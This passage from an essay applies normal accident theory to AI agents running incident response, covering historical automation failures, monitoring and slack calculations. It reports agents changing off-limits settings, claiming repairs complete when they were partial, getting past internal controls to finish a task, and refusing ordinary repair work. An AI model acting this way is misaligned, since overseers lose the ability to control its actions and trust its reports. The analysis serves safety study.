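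Hawley also questions how much improving practice could achieve. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect a fully automatic one. The Army added checks to the decision to fire and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much.

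### Trading at machine speed

The Patriot crews had about a minute to intervene, but computers had by then coupled financial markets so tightly that people there had no time to do so.

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account of the crash of 6 May 2010 that September. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its algorithm to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of that size had taken more than five hours.

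High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although few real buyers were left. The algorithm used volume to judge how much the market could absorb, and volume was a misleading measure, much as the pressurizer gauge was for the operators at Three Mile Island.

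Share indices that were already down about 4% that day fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, shares worth more than $56 billion changed hands, and more than 20,000 of the trades were at prices at least 60% away from those of a few moments before. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The pause was too short for a person to diagnose the problem, but it provided enough slack for buyers to return.

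The cause is still disputed. Scharre notes that in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and that independent researchers pointed to several causes acting together. According to most accounts, automated trading at least made the fall worse.

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, caused a similar failure on its own. In an order of October 2013, the SEC found that Knight had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to market. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders without tracking how many had already gone through. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in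 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Much of this resembles the accidents in Perrow's book. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. Engineers looking for the fault then removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers malfunction as well. The SEC also found ordinary neglect, since no second technician had checked the installation and Knight had no automatic control to stop orders when its holdings exceeded its limits.

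The futures exchange had a pause ready in 2010 and Knight had none in 2012, which largely explains why the first run of bad trades ended by itself and the second went on for 45 minutes. Regulators have since introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices move too fast. Scharre reports that a handful of these pauses occur on an average day and that more than 1,000 occurred on one day in August 2015. In the payment service, a cap on how much traffic an agent may move in a minute would do the same job.

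### The person as a buffer

Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used the Patriot shootdowns and the 2010 crash to argue about autonomous weapons, which nobody had yet built in large numbers. For Scharre, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own, while a semi-autonomous one waits for a person to authorize each target. Scharre assumes that both kinds work well under most conditions and asks what happens when they don't.

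Scharre starts from Perrow's claim that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually fail. Modern weapons contain millions of lines of code, and nobody can test every combination of states. He then turns from how often a weapon fails to how much harm it does before somebody can correct it, which he calls its damage potential. This grows with the size of the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's range, the speed of its attacks and the delay before a person can step in.

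Three anti-radar weapons differ in how much damage faulty target recognition could cause. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli-built Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours and dives into any enemy radar it finds. If both had the same fault, the Harpy would have far more time and space in which to find a wrong target, though it could still hit only one. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out.

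Scharre adds that copies of the same software share its flaws. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same terrible mistake at the same moment, but a fleet of identical machines might. Enemies would look for ways to cause such common-mode failures.

A person who approves each attack therefore loosens the coupling. One failure leads to one wrong shot, and the person can withhold approval for the next. Scharre compares this to a circuit breaker in a market. One example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when his warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The cause was sunlight reflecting off clouds.

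Scharre is less hopeful about high-reliability organizations because he doubts that every branch of every country's forces could match the US Navy's success with submarine safety. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After it began a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE in 1963, it lost only one more, which had not been certified under the programme.

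People can adapt to surprises and machines can't, and reliable organizations depend on people who improvise. Only by combining these two separate points can one conclude that reliable organizations lose their flexibility once people leave the loop, and Scharre did not make that claim in 2016. The first point is weaker now. Scharre acknowledged in a footnote that a more general AI might adapt to new situations, and by 2026 Microsoft's agent was choosing different repairs for the same symptom. The point about identical copies does not depend on machines being inflexible, so it has held up better.

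A person approved the Patriot's shot at the Tornado, so the human buffer was present and failed. Scharre replies that people prevented a series of further shootdowns by taking back control. That is plausible, but it depends on a comparison with a hypothetical Patriot that nobody could stop. Patriot crews also shared the same drills and trust in the machine, so their mistakes were less independent than Scharre's contrast between soldiers and software suggests.

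Time also limits how well people can act as a buffer, especially in the most tightly coupled systems. Scharre cites chess, where a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but not with only 30 to 60 seconds per move. At least 30 countries already have defences that can fire without waiting for approval, because a mass of incoming rockets would overwhelm anyone asked to approve each shot.

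### Blaming the way the software was bought

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that people who apply either theory to military software begin their analysis too late, when the system is already in service and others have decided what it must do and how its screens will look. Ding's alternative, software development lifecycle theory, attributes accidents to a "waterfall" method of buying software. Officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its operators have little say until the final tests, when the design is too expensive to change.

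Accidents with automated systems come about in three ways. The controls may confuse people under pressure, designers may fail to learn how crews use the system, or testers may find a fault that nobody fixes. The second happened at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, when a Scud missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot computer that should have tracked it lost accuracy the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

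Ding tested the idea on four cases. Three were accidents that other writers had explained with the older theories. In each, Ding looked for evidence that only the new theory would predict, such as a known fault that better training could not have fixed.

On the *Vincennes*, crew members misjudged whether the airliner was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had used similar equipment at sea in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but RCA left it out, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads during combat. The Navy discussed the specification in one meeting of a few hours.

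A rival account of the same mistake is that Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received correct data showing a descent, but for the Navy aircraft. This would be a clear example of the kind of accident Perrow described. Ding reasonably answers that designers should have foreseen the confusion and made the system announce such changes, but in hindsight people can say that designers should have foreseen nearly any interaction.

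The Patriot case is strongest for the Tornado shootdown, where the faults had been known for years. Ding accepts that the F/A-18 shootdown fits normal accident theory best.

The third accident was the collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship had touch-screen steering with a backup mode that let different stations take over control, and the crew lost track of who was controlling which propeller. The designers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical throttles. Investigators also found that the crew was exhausted and poorly trained, which are problems a high-reliability theorist would look for.

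The last case is a success. In August 2021 the United States and its allies and partners flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with planning software from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, which works in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

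Ding explains very well why known faults survive, which both older theories treat rather briefly. The cases are weaker evidence that waterfall procurement raises the accident rate. The three accidents and one success leave out waterfall systems that worked for decades, as Patriot and Aegis mostly did, and quickly updated software that failed. Knight's loss, for example, began with an update. Ding concedes that Kabul was a single operation, and that a planning error there might have sent a plane to the wrong airport, which is much less serious than shooting one down.

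The theory is also less of a rival to Perrow's than it appears. Perrow blamed designers too, and the misleading light at Three Mile Island was a design decision. Ding also connects the two, arguing that the way the military buys software can be why its systems end up complex and tightly coupled. For AI, the practical lesson is to involve operators while the design can still change.

### The first claims that AI would have normal accidents

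Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, moved the argument from weapons to AI in general, based on four premises. AI systems are opaque, so operators can only infer how they work inside. They are fast and, when networked, tightly coupled, so a supervisor may not be able to stop an error in time. The people who build and run them have goals besides safety, such as deadlines and performance. Competition makes all three problems worse, since rivals hide their methods, attack each other's systems and rush. Maas concluded that many uses of AI might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

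The first premise is the most interesting and the loosest. An opaque model does match some of Perrow's marks of complexity, such as indirect information and limited understanding. But Perrow's complexity is about how parts affect each other, and a single opaque model can give a baffling answer without interacting with anything. Maas made the sharper argument that it may be unclear what a near miss would look like in an opaque system, so operators would get few warnings. If this is right, it is a problem for high-reliability theory, because an organization can't study small failures it doesn't notice.

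Maas also named two exceptions. When slow human institutions act on an AI's output, as courts do with software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, people have time to catch errors. And in fields such as healthcare, everyone involved wants safety and has a reason to share lessons. Neither exception holds on a battlefield. These sensible limits mean that the theory applies to particular uses of AI, depending on how quickly an output leads to an action that nobody can undo.

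The proposed remedies were to slow systems down or limit their independence outside the settings they were built for, to share incident reports, and to vary designs so that one flaw would not make every system fail. Maas called these remedies "largely speculative". The evidence that AI systems were prone to normal accidents was also thin. The best cases were the Patriot shootdowns and the market crash, but the machines in both followed rules written by people, so neither case could show whether systems that learn their behaviour from data would be more prone to accidents.

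In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed the AI of the time on Perrow's chart as complex but not yet tightly coupled. They expected it to become tightly coupled as developers connected models to each other and to other equipment, for example by letting a language model operate a car's brakes and steering. They argued that a normal accident was "only a matter of time" if developers kept building AI the same way.

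Bianchi and colleagues added two properties, availability and incompleteness, to Perrow's two. Availability means that almost anyone can get hold of AI models, unlike nuclear reactors. This multiplies the number of places where something can go wrong and spreads the technology far beyond any group of careful organizations. In the arithmetic of inevitable accidents, it raises *n*, the number of chances for an accident, and may also raise *p*, the probability of an accident each time. Incompleteness means that AI works only up to some level of accuracy, and less well on cases unlike its training data. They argue that whether people would accept a nuclear plant that worked 80% of the time depends on what happens the other 20% of the time.

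They wrote that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow did not count Chernobyl as a system accident. None of their cases of AI going wrong is a system accident either, and most are component failures. A translation program turned "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a man's arrest, and a voice assistant answered a child's request for a song with pornography. Each of these came from a single wrong output.

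They suggested keeping coupling loose with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. This would help when a child orders toys by voice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in effect had such a screen, but a confirmation adds slack only if the person has the time and knowledge to say no.

### Early advice on preventing AI accidents

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, drew three lessons from high-reliability theory. The first was that people and AI working together should follow the five processes of reliable organizations. The AI should watch for anomalies and near misses in its own behaviour, in the human team and in its surroundings. Several different models should work together so that one model's error does not decide the outcome. People should be able to predict what the AI will do, and the AI should know enough about everyone's expertise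 to send each problem to the right person.

The note's second lesson was to avoid using AI where the organization around it cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. It picked out 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers at a public event could check each alarm by hand, but an officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, could not. The software is equally accurate in both settings, but the officer with the body camera has less slack for catching its errors. This is the most persuasive part of the note, because it gives a manager a reason to refuse a particular use.

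The third lesson is more doubtful. Dietterich wanted the AI to look for overconfidence, complacency and even hubris in the human team, and to have the power to halt operations when it found them. Like a sailor's authority to stop flying on an aircraft carrier, this power works only if stopping leaves the system in a safe state. The AI would also be one more safety device that can fail and interact with the rest, which is the problem Perrow describes in his fourth premise.

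The note argues carefully but by analogy, and it also assumes throughout that the five processes cause reliability, which the research on aircraft carriers and power grids never established.

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) tried to turn both theories into an assessment that engineers could complete, listing what to rate before an AI system goes into use. They accepted Shrivastava and colleagues' view that high-reliability theory describes an organization while its good habits last and normal accident theory describes it after its practices have drifted.

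Four of the ratings concern whether people could intervene: the delay before the AI's output takes effect, how far people can observe the system's state, how often somebody looks, and how easily an operator could correct a failure. In the payment service, an agent's change to the routing takes effect in seconds, the agent's reasoning is hard to inspect, and nobody watches between alerts, so the first three ratings are poor. The fourth is good if an engineer can switch the agent off and restore the old routes, which makes ease of correction the most important property for the owner to protect.

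Other ratings cover the worst damage a malicious person could do with the AI's controls, how tightly the AI is coupled to other parts, how complex the interactions are, how much energy the system contains, and how far its use has outpaced people's understanding of it. The energy rating addresses Leveson and colleagues' complaint that Perrow's chart leaves out how dangerous a system's contents are.

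Like Perrow's chart, the scheme depends on judgement. The guide rates coupling from one to five in one passage and as loose, medium or tight in another, and its section on the ratings reports no test of whether two engineers would score the same system the same way. Williams and Yampolskiy also change the theory slightly, writing that decentralization loosens coupling and increases complexity, whereas Perrow had argued that complexity calls for decentralized decisions.

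They give the only count in the four works. Of 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures, eight involved some malicious intent. In three of these, people manipulated AI systems into producing offensive output. Hackers were responsible for two, and one was a faked video of a public official. In the other two, programs worked against each other, as when automated editors on Wikipedia kept undoing each other's changes. So more than 90% of the reported incidents were accidents in the everyday sense. The count doesn't show how many were accidents in Perrow's sense, because nobody sorted them into single failures and interacting ones.

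They also saw a danger in AI that explains itself. An alarm that reports only a malfunction leaves people to look for the cause, but a fluent wrong explanation sends them to the wrong place. They anticipated cases like that of an engineer who might receive a confident brief from an AI at 2:33 in the morning that names the wrong cause.

### What later events could confirm or refute

None of the four works reported an experiment or an accident rate. They established by argument that Perrow's reasons for expecting system accidents apply to an AI system if it is opaque, acts quickly and is connected to things that cannot wait. Nobody had yet measured whether such systems have more serious accidents than the people or older software they replace. Several narrower claims can be checked.

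| Claim | Made by | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in fast AI systems spread before a supervisor can halt them | Maas | Time from the first fault to the first useful human action |
| Varied designs limit the spread of a flaw | Maas, Dietterich | How often different models make the same mistake |
| An AI that monitors the team can safely halt operations | Dietterich | A record of needless and harmful halts |
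| Fewer than one incident in ten involves malice | Williams and Yampolskiy | Later incidents, counted the same way |
| A confirmation step loosens coupling | Bianchi and colleagues | How often people reject a wrong proposal |

Some premises of the 2023 essay are already out of date. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that few systems connected one AI model to another, that AI systems were highly specialized, and that they could not take on tasks they were not designed for. By 2026 LaunchDarkly had three agents passing work along from an alert to a proposed code change, and Microsoft's agent was diagnosing faults in thousands of different services. Developers had connected models together, as the essay forecast, and sooner than its cautious wording suggested. The outages and agent experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide the first evidence on whether the expected accident will follow.

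The prediction that an accident is "only a matter of time" can't be proved wrong, and neither can Perrow's claim of inevitability, because neither says when. A testable forecast would give a rate, such as one system accident a year costing over $100 million among payment services run by AI agents. It would also need the rate for similar services run by people, since Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes without any AI agents.

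## Would AI management loosen or tighten coupling?

Perrow called two parts tightly coupled when trouble passes from one to the other before anyone can respond. AI management could loosen coupling because agents may respond faster than people, but it could also tighten coupling because owners may then leave less time for a response. People who expect AI to make systems safer mostly write about the agents' speed, while those who expect the opposite mostly write about how owners will use that speed.

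### The slack test

Operators contain a failure if

detection + diagnosis + action < slack,

where slack is the time between the start of the failure and the moment it damages another part. Action includes the wait for a repair to take effect, because a restarted server that is still loading has not stopped anything yet. The Amazon agent that posted a diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds was fast enough if the next failure was an hour away, and too slow if it was ten minutes away.

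To apply the test to the payment service, suppose it has 100 faults a year. Its payment queue and spare servers give it 60 minutes of slack, and its engineers need about 50 minutes to fix each fault, so they contain all 100. The company then puts AI agents in charge, and they fix 95 of the faults in 5 minutes each. They give up on the other five after 5 minutes and call the engineers, who take their usual 50 minutes.

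If the company keeps its 60 minutes of slack, no fault spreads. The agents fix the 95 easier faults with 55 minutes to spare, up from ten when engineers handled them, and the engineers fix the five hard ones after 55 minutes.

Eventually, though, somebody will notice that the company is paying for servers that are nearly always idle. Suppose it cuts the slack to 6 minutes, just enough for the agents. They still contain the 95, but the other five now spread because the engineers finish 49 minutes too late.

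| Arrangement | Slack | Average response | Faults contained | Faults that spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers only | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 100 | 0 |
| AI first, same slack | 60 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 100 | 0 |
| AI first, less slack | 6 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 95 | 5 |

Response times improve by 85% and are the same in the last two rows, so they don't show that the company has gone from no spreading faults to five a year. Those five are likely to include the strange combinations that worried Perrow, since the agents can fix the rest. People can also no longer stand in for the agents, so if the agents are out of action for a day, every fault that day spreads.

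Keeping the slack isn't enough by itself, because the agent can use it up before calling anyone. If there are 60 minutes of slack and engineers need 50 to fix a hard fault, an agent that spends 15 minutes on it first leaves them only 45. The owner can make it a rule that the agent hands over within ten minutes, which is the slack minus the time people need.

### What AI could loosen

Faster detection is the most plausible gain, because catching a problem early leaves more slack for dealing with it. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers unnecessarily. Agents remove that constraint, so a company could run thousands of checks instead of fifty and have an agent investigate a queue that is only slightly longer than usual. Tane is building a product that does this, but the argument doesn't depend on the product.

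AI also speeds up diagnosis, according to the companies' own accounts. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's system for testing and building code breaks. Its median time to a first analysis is 14 minutes, and it has sometimes identified the cause in four minutes or less. Engineers still review and merge its repairs. Anthropic gives no comparable median for engineers working alone, so the size of the gain is unclear.

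AI agents find it harder to finish a repair than to start one. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 20 repair tasks in running copies of workplace and shopping applications, with an hour for each attempt. The agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. An attempt passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the repair lasted and the agent had changed nothing off limits. The best combination, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time. Fu and colleagues chose tasks that strong models find difficult, so agents should do better on everyday faults, but the 95% in the payment example is generous.

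A second test comes closer to measuring slack. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a running web application and injected about 60 faults in an hour, each lasting 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it. Most of the better methods detected faults in about three minutes. The method that repaired the most, a fixed set of rules with no language model, repaired 2.4% of them in time. For successful repairs, each method's median time was between about 7 and 13 minutes, roughly as long as the slack or longer.

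That result is worse than most real services would produce. Tian and colleagues used cheaper models, ran each agent only once every two minutes, and kept about six faults active at a time. One of the agents handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish when a run contained only five, although those runs differed in other ways too.

AI could also make some interactions easier to understand. The operators at Three Mile Island had most of the readings they needed but could not put them together in time. Anthropic's agent first reads a log of earlier incidents, then has several copies of the model examine different records at once. The model added one entry to the log after an engineer guessed from a settings file, as a reminder to query the data before theorizing. An interaction that takes people an hour to understand is complex in Perrow's sense, but it becomes less complex if an agent can trace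 it in four minutes.

Rehearsal gets much cheaper with AI. Carrier crews need weeks at sea to practise, whereas Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 attempts on working copies of applications, at an average model cost of $0.81 to $6.27 each. At $2 an attempt, the owner of a system with 1,000 parts could rehearse all 499,500 possible pairs of failures for about $1 million, but every set of three would cost about $330 million. These figures exclude the computers that run the copy, and one attempt per pair is little practice. A large company could still rehearse every pair, which no human crew could do, but only a sample of the sets of three. The copy would also have to behave like the real system and reproduce the behaviour of outside systems it connects to, such as banks.

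The most lasting gain would come from a looser design. Leveson and colleagues argued that engineers couple parts tightly because it is cheaper or improves performance. If AI makes software cheap to write, splitting a service into parts that can fail separately also becomes cheaper. Anthropic's team already puts most of its changes behind feature flags, which are switches that turn new code on or off. When about 44 tests stopped running one evening, Claude traced the problem to a flag that somebody had turned on that morning. A colleague turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. The flag was as important to the recovery as Claude was, because it let the team undo one change without touching anything else. There is little evidence yet on how often companies use cheaper programming to separate parts in this way rather than to add new features.

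### How owners use up the gains

The work of David Woods, who studied how people work with complex technology at Ohio State University, suggests that AI management would tighten coupling. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) stated a "law of stretched systems", which holds that every system runs at its capacity and that people will use any improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity". Woods noted that many researchers had already seen this pattern, and quoted a study of the 1991 Gulf War. Much of the new equipment was designed to ease the operators' work, but commanders used it to demand more from them. In a 2025 interview, summarized in Counter Errorism's *Episode 15*, Woods added that leaders rarely use a new capability to create a safe buffer.

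The company that cut its slack to 6 minutes was following this law. The US Army was roughly doing the same when it made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and let crews' training shrink. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of a highly optimized global supply chain, in which a minor disruption could set off rapid cascading failures because there is little to stop them.

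Tempo can rise even if the buffers stay the same. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and concludes that only AI agents can check it fast enough. Tane similarly complains that slow incident response limits how fast teams can release software. If so, faster response would allow more releases, which bring more faults. If the payment service released eight times as many changes and its faults rose in proportion, it would have 800 faults a year. Agents that fixed 95% would leave 40 for the engineers, eight times as many as before. Anthropic still requires a named owner and an approval for every change, which may keep faults from rising that fast.

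Woods's pattern is better understood as a steady pressure than as a law. Owners can resist it if they decide in advance what they will not give up. Air traffic controllers have kept their wide spacing, and the Navy kept its submarine safety programme for decades. Both had rules that protected slack from people who wanted to use it.

In *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, Allspaw (2026) applies to generative AI a sequence that Woods and Sidney Dekker described. A new tool brings new abilities, so managers expect more from its users. The tool also creates work that its designers did not anticipate. Users develop private workarounds, and from a distance everything seems to run smoothly. Then something happens that the workarounds don't catch, and others blame human error.

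In Allspaw's version for incident response, an agent summarizes alerts and suggests diagnoses, but its summary sometimes omits an odd detail that a veteran would have spotted. Experienced engineers learn to check its answers against their own knowledge of the system. Newcomers who have always had the agent never build that knowledge, so they understand the system mainly through the agent's account. The company rewards fast resolution and sets aside no time for checking. One day the agent confidently diagnoses a common fault that hides an uncommon one, and the engineer applies the wrong repair and makes things worse. The official explanation is that the engineer should have verified the diagnosis before acting.

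Allspaw constructed this case to see whether the pattern was plausible, so it is not evidence that the pattern is common. It does illustrate losses that a slack calculation can miss. The time an engineer spends checking an agent's answer is slack, and the engineer's separate understanding of the system is redundancy. Neither appears in a budget, so a company can lose both without anyone deciding to cut them. A company could check whether this is happening by asking engineers to diagnose a sample of incidents before they see the agent's answer, and comparing newcomers with veterans over a few years.

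Loss of practice affects veterans as well. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from fields including medicine, journalism and defence. It lists six recurring risks, including "capability erosion", in which people who routinely hand over difficult work become less able to step in when the machine fails. The paper proposes a model of how one risk feeds another but does not test it or measure how fast skills fade. In the payment example, the engineers used to handle 100 faults a year and now handle five, all of them hard. The agents have already used five minutes of the hour when the engineers start. If lack of practice slowed the engineers from 50 minutes to 55, they would use up the rest of the hour and the five faults would spread, even though the company had kept all its slack.

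### Shared models and opaque ones

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that if many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can use that weakness against all of them. They compare this to the years when worms spread easily because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

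AI agents can also be disrupted without an attacker. During the Incident-Arena tests, one model's provider could not serve it fast enough, and in more than a third of that model's failures the agent never reported that it had finished. Some providers' safeguards against hacking also made models refuse ordinary repair tasks, although retrying usually worked. An engineer could switch to a second model from a different company, but a payment service whose agents, backup agents and monitoring all used the same provider would lose all three at once if that provider failed. This is the common-mode failure that made a third check nearly useless in the backup calculation.

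An agent's opacity affects how long people need to take over from it. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) explains why this opacity is hard to avoid. Under Ashby's law, a controller must be more complex to handle a larger variety of situations, so the complexity that lets an agent deal with thousands of different faults also makes it hard for people to predict. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects this to get worse as models improve, because more capable agents need not become more like people. In a recent security incident, agents at OpenAI exploited unknown flaws to get past internal controls and finish a task, which no sensible colleague would have done.

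One remedy is to make agents explain themselves, and a short explanation that an engineer can check against a gauge is probably more useful than a long one that covers everything. Ahmed and colleagues report that detailed explanations can overload people, who then fall back on accepting the machine's answer.

### How far a failure spreads

The slack test deals with one link at a time. To estimate how far trouble travels, suppose that each failure causes on average r others. One failure then causes r more, those cause r², and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

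1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade ends only when no parts are left to fail or somebody cuts the links. The formula assumes that r stays constant, but it may not in a real cascade. When one server fails and its traffic moves to the others, each has less spare capacity, so r can rise as the cascade continues.

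The same increase in r does far more damage when r is already close to 1. Raising r by 0.1 takes the total from 2 to 2.5 if r started at 0.5, and from 5 to 10 if it started at 0.8. A company that removes a little slack from a loosely coupled system may notice no harm for years, and wrongly conclude that it can safely do the same in its next system.

| Mechanism | Effect on r | Why |
|---|---|---|
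| Faster detection and repair | Lowers it | Fewer failures last long enough to damage a neighbour |
| Better understanding of interactions | Lowers it | Operators act on the right part first |
| Cheap rehearsal | Lowers it | Owners find some dangerous links in advance and remove them |
| Separable design | Lowers it | Each failure has fewer neighbours to reach |
| Less slack | Raises it | More failures outlast the time available |
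| Higher tempo | Raises it | Faults overlap and compete for the same attention and spare capacity |
| One model in many places | Raises it | A case that defeats one agent also defeats its neighbour |
| Opaque agents and unpractised people | Raises it | Takeovers last longer |

A shared model can also start several failures at once. If a faulty update breaks 20 agents and r is 0.5, the expected total is 40 failures, compared with two if only one agent breaks.

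Repairs can also raise r, because a repair can break something else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fast agents cut r from 0.5 to 0.2 but cause three new failures for every ten they treat. That adds 0.3, which brings r back to 0.5. Fu and colleagues give some reason to take this risk seriously. Of 1,948 failed attempts, 448 involved a change to a setting that the task had put off limits, and at least 261 of those changes were in a different subsystem from the fault. An unauthorized change does not always cause a new failure, so these figures are not an estimate of r. Until outage records and experiments with groups of agents provide an estimate, the formula is mainly useful for comparing designs.

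### When the repair makes things worse

Tane's essay of 21 August 2026 proposes that AI agents take over the first response to every alert. They would close false alarms, investigate several possible causes at once, and fix what they could. They would call an engineer only for truly new problems, with the evidence already assembled. Tane suggests that teams start by giving an agent read-only access and their noisiest alert, then count over two weeks how often the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. The trial is sensible and easy to run, but a noisy alert is one that fires often, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how the agent would behave in an unusual emergency.

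Hochstein replied the next day. He predicts that some teams will do what Tane proposes, giving agents permission to act without asking, and that in many cases the agents will succeed. One day, though, they will meet a problem too complicated for them and make it worse by trying to repair it instead of calling a person. They may try several more times before they call somebody or an engineer notices that something is very wrong. The engineer then has to understand the original problem, the effects of each failed repair and the behaviour of the agents, which may still be working on it. Hochstein imagines people fighting the agents for control.

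Under the slack test, the failed repairs both use up slack and lengthen the diagnosis that follows. If the payment agents tried for 20 minutes and left a mess that took the engineers 90 minutes to understand and repair, the total would be 110 minutes against 60.

Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent can recognize that a problem is beyond it. The test results support Hochstein's view. On *Incident-Arena* tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts, and in 549 of those they reported that the work was complete. In another 329 attempts, an agent completed the correct repair but still failed a safety check, most often because it had kept making changes. Tian and colleagues found that four methods running on one model led to between 24% and 51% more degraded service than if nobody had acted. With another model, the same four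 methods left users better off than if nobody had acted, so an owner could not have predicted the harm from the method alone.

None of these tests measured whether agents called for help at the right time, so an agent with clear instructions to do so might perform better. People also make failures worse, as engineers at Knight Capital did when they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working. The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, describes every action by an operator as a gamble, including those that turn out well. Agents can act again more quickly than people can, and their reasoning is less familiar to whoever takes over.

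Cook also observed that new technology can remove frequent small failures and create opportunities for rare large ones. If so, Tane could be right about the number of incidents and Hochstein about the worst of them, and whether to use agents would depend on how much the small and large failures cost. Suppose that an ordinary fault costs the payment company $10,000 when engineers handle it and $1,000 when agents do. At 95 faults a year, the agents would save $855,000 annually. One extra disaster per decade would cancel the savings if it cost more than about $8.5 million, and Knight lost more than 50 times that amount in 45 minutes.

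Narayanan and Kapoor offer a way to keep much of the saving. They argue for resilience, which means that owners assume some failures will get through and prepare to limit the damage and recover. They recommend giving each agent access only to what its task requires, making its changes reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop operations when some measure crosses a preset limit. They oppose having a person approve every action because, they argue, in most settings people would end up approving everything without looking, or the company would lose out to a less careful competitor.

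These measures address much of Hochstein's worry. The payment company could allow an agent two reversible repairs per incident and then lock it out, which would prevent both the long series of failed attempts and the fight for control. Some designers already separate investigating a system from changing it. *AOI* (2026) describes a system in which one component investigates with read-only access and another makes changes through a controlled gate. A speaker at a 2025 conference of the computing association USENIX wanted every change by an agent to come with a preview, a reason and a person's confirmation.

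A confirmation takes minutes, however, so it works only where the owner has kept that much slack. With 6 minutes of slack, the payment company would have to rely on automatic limits. Cutting slack therefore also removes most of the ways people can supervise the agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to provide much of the incentive to control AI, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. That is true of an agent that fails every day, but it is less convincing for the company in the example, which saves money every month and has a spreading fault about once every ten weeks, with its customers bearing part of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation should cover harm like this that the company doesn't pay for.

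### Could a superhuman operator abolish complexity?

The argument so far assumes that agents will sometimes meet faults they cannot understand. The strongest objection to Perrow is that they won't. Perrow's definition makes complexity depend partly on who runs the system, so an operator that understood everything at once would face no complex interactions. The same plant would then have no normal accidents, and Perrow's theory would turn out to be about human operators.

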